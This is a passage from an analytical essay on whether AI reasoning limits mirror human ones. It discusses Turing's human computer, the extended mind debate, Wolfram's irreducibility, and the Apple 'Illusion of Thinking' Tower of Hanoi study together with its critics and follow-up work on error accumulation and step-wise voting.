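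One way to fix the argument is to claim that people are generally intelligent even without aids. This is plausible, since people without writing make tools, negotiate, raise children and plan for the winter. But AGI is usually defined by the intellectual work that people do now, and they do most of it with aids. The other way is to assume in both premises that people have paper, but that greatly changes the limits on human iteration.

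Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) gave computer science its standard model of a machine, which he based on a person calculating on paper. Turing imagined a "computer", which then meant someone who calculated for a living, writing symbols in the squares of an exercise book. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once and has only a finite number of states of mind. What they do next depends on their state of mind and the symbols they are looking at. Turing then described a machine that does the same, with a tape in place of the exercise book. Only the supply of paper is unlimited, and with enough of it this limited person can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules.

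Turing also imagined that the person stops after every step and forgets the work. At each sitting they read a note explaining how to continue, do one step and write the next note. A language model with a chain of thought works similarly, and the theorem of Li and colleagues about written steps is a similar result for transformers. Unlike Turing's person, however, a real model has a maximum text length and can make mistakes.

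Philosophers disagree about whether the paper a person works on can be part of their thinking or is only an aid to it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that it can be part. They describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when part of it happens outside. For the notebook to count, they require that Otto always have it with him, be able to use it easily and trust what is written in it. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a tool doesn't become part of a thought just because someone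 uses it while thinking.

The comparison with models doesn't depend on who is right, as long as the same rule applies to both sides. If a person may use paper and a computer, a model may write intermediate tokens and run programs. Applied strictly, the rule also means that a model must answer without doing either if the person may use no aids.

That strict rule may be unfair to the model. People working in their heads often talk to themselves silently, and an ordinary model can do this only in its output. Someone who counts a chain of thought as silent speech would let the model write one even when the person has no paper. The model would then have a large advantage, because its chain of thought leaves an exact record.

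### Computations without a shortcut

Wolfram gives the most explicit account of what people and networks can each do without tools in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, which he wrote when ChatGPT still used a version of GPT-3. He thinks it quite possible that a big enough network can do whatever is "readily accessible to immediate human thinking", but he doesn't think this is possible for computation in general.

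His reason is what he calls computational irreducibility. Some long computations have a shortcut, such as finding the last digit of a large power of 7. For others, he says, the only way to find out what happens is to go through every step. Repeated squaring and the cellular automaton Rule 110 are probably irreducible, at least in their hard cases.

Wolfram argues that training can't get around this, because a network learns by finding regularities that let it compress its examples, and a computation without a shortcut has few regularities. The network could memorise many cases and pick up a few patterns, but it could never guarantee the right answer in a new case. He concludes that it has to use an ordinary program, as people do.

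Wolfram thinks the limit applies to brains too. He suspects that people have chosen their everyday mental tasks to avoid irreducible computation, and he considers it practically impossible to run a nontrivial program in one's head. In his later essay, he adds that brains and language models both have a limited "outer loop" that feeds output back in as input. He attributes the brain's limit partly to working memory. On this view, brains and language models do not differ in kind in their ability to iterate.

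People used to assume that writing essays was too hard for computers. Wolfram infers from ChatGPT's success that writing an essay takes less computation than people thought, not that computers can now skip the steps of an irreducible process.

Wolfram's position partly supports both sides of the dispute, but much depends on the word "readily". Even experts can't readily invent a gadget or prove a theorem by immediate thinking. Wolfram says that irreducible computation mattered little for much of human history but that modern technology depends on it. So a network that could do everything people readily do might still fall well short of an engineer with a computer. Wolfram's claim about brains is also a little too strong, because Rüdiger Gamm ran a simple program in his head when he did 60 steps of long division.

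### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a public argument about nearly all of these points. They gave four kinds of puzzle to models that reason in writing and made the puzzles steadily larger.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one first moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

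M(n) = 2 × M(n−1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

In Tower of Hanoi, five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to change sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

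Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, comparing versions that reason at length with versions that don't. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size both versions scored zero. Claude with reasoning solved puzzles with five disks almost every time, less than 80% of the time with seven, and hardly ever with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed completely, the model began to write less reasoning, though it had plenty of tokens left. Even giving the models the method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded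 that the models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens, and 13 exceed the limit at 82,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600. In an earlier version, Lawsen had put the largest possible puzzle at six or seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their reasoning. Lawsen withdrew this and now suggests that models stop early because they treat the list as too long to write out.

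Lawrence Chan partly confirmed this in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. When he repeated the test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens. It gave the correct method, then produced a wrong list without working it out. He sees this as good judgement, and it would explain why the reasoning got shorter.

The limit on output length doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move typically comes at about move 40 of 255, long before the model could run out of room. They also removed towers of more than 12 disks from the study. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

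Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was correct. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple researchers had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which has no solution, and had counted every attempt as a failure. They now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say their finding still holds because most models already fail with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

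**Small errors.** The sudden drop may also be partly a matter of arithmetic. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that is equally reliable on every move still does far worse on a slightly taller tower:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

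In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), researchers asked language models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, and shuffled the disk labels so that the models couldn't rely on a memorised answer. Accuracy fell as the number of requested moves rose, in a pattern that fitted a formula for the accumulation of small random errors. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' reasoning doesn't break down.

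A constant error rate can't fully explain Claude's results. Going from seven disks to eight roughly doubles the moves, so at a constant error rate it would roughly square the chance of success. Even if Claude solved only 60% with seven disks, it should have solved about 36% with eight, but it solved almost none. Its errors must have become more frequent as the list grew. Sinha and colleagues found the same in their adding task, where mistakes led to further mistakes.

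Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models go wrong because they choose tokens partly at random. DeepSeek-R1 normally makes these random choices, and it succeeded 18.2% of the time with eight disks and failed with nine. It failed completely with eight when the randomness was removed, so random choice isn't the cause. But a model that always picks its top-scoring token can still misjudge where a disk is, so the test doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

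### A million moves

If small errors are the problem, checking each move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Each call to a language model produces only one move. An ordinary program passes the new position to the next call, so no call has to read a long history.

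For every move, the system asks for answers repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. It throws out replies with warning signs such as the wrong format, since a model that gets the format wrong may have got the move wrong too. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

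With p at 99% and k at 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 96 million, and the system has about a 99% chance of solving the puzzle with 20 disks. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail within a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models that didn't write out their reasoning were good enough.

The arrangement resembles Turing's forgetful computer, with several clerks voting on each step. People decided what counted as a step, and a program did the bookkeeping, so the result isn't evidence that a model can organise a million moves itself. It does show that a network can be reliable enough for each step even if it makes too many errors to finish a long computation alone. Larger models help too, but more slowly, because each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a model must halve its error rate to keep the same chance of success.

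Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again saw accuracy fall sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than half. They assume that a model that follows a procedure would get worse gradually, so they read a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching. But their description of the Tower of Hanoi includes the formula behind the table above, which implies that accuracy would also drop suddenly for a model that follows the procedure with a few slips.

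### Does human failure excuse the models?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, welcomed the Apple study. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he concedes that many people also go wrong with eight disks, but he doesn't think this excuses the models, because we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. He thinks AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he complains that companies promise a revolutionary technology and then ask for sympathy because people make mistakes too.

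Chan answers that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would write a program instead. He cares about the kind of intelligence that notices when a program would be better and writes one. If AGI has to include flawless execution by hand, he readily says that people don't meet that standard.

The disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. If AGI means matching people, then a failure that intelligent people share can't disqualify a model, and the argument from human limits works. On Marcus's definition the argument fails, because people wouldn't meet the standard themselves and its first premise would be false. But under that definition it is hard to see why the network has to supply the reliability alone, when a computer program can supply it.

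Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and most of their answers were correct, although he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. Marcus takes such results as support for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, but he adds that retrieving a well-known program doesn't show that a model understands the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. This is a fair reason to ban tools when the question is what the network can do alone. Chan's rule seems fairer for judging AGI, since the person in the comparison may also use a computer. A puzzle with no published program would test understanding better than the Tower of Hanoi does.

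Marcus also argues that people fail for lack of memory, while models have gigabytes of it. But most of those gigabytes hold parameters, which the model can't change while it works, so it has to keep track of the disks through its text. This gives it more to work with than a person without paper, but less than a person with a real puzzle, where the pegs show the position after every move. A fair human test, which neither Marcus nor Chan cites, would ask people to list 255 moves in writing, with no disks and no drawing.

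Iman Mirzadeh, who led the Apple study with Parshin Shojaee, told Marcus they were arguing that the models' process isn't logical, not that "humans don't have any limits". Mirzadeh's reason was that the models fail even when they are given the method and only need to follow it. Chan replied that the models have already learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so giving it to them again adds nothing. Shojaee and colleagues then gave models the method for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again found no improvement. Both results are consistent with a model that has learned the method but makes mistakes while carrying it out, as people also do.

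Claude's failure on River Crossing with three pairs is harder to excuse, because the solution has only 11 moves and Claude typically went wrong after about four. Chan points out that the solver must search among many possible crossings, while the Tower of Hanoi needs only a fixed routine. But he also noticed that models do much better when the puzzle has a traditional name such as "missionaries and cannibals", and that Claude sometimes gives the right answer after its reasoning has failed to find it. He takes this as a sign of memorised solutions and calls it the best case for the Apple researchers. Neither the length of the list nor the limits of human memory explains this failure, and a shortage of iteration doesn't either, because the model had 64,000 tokens to search for a solution.
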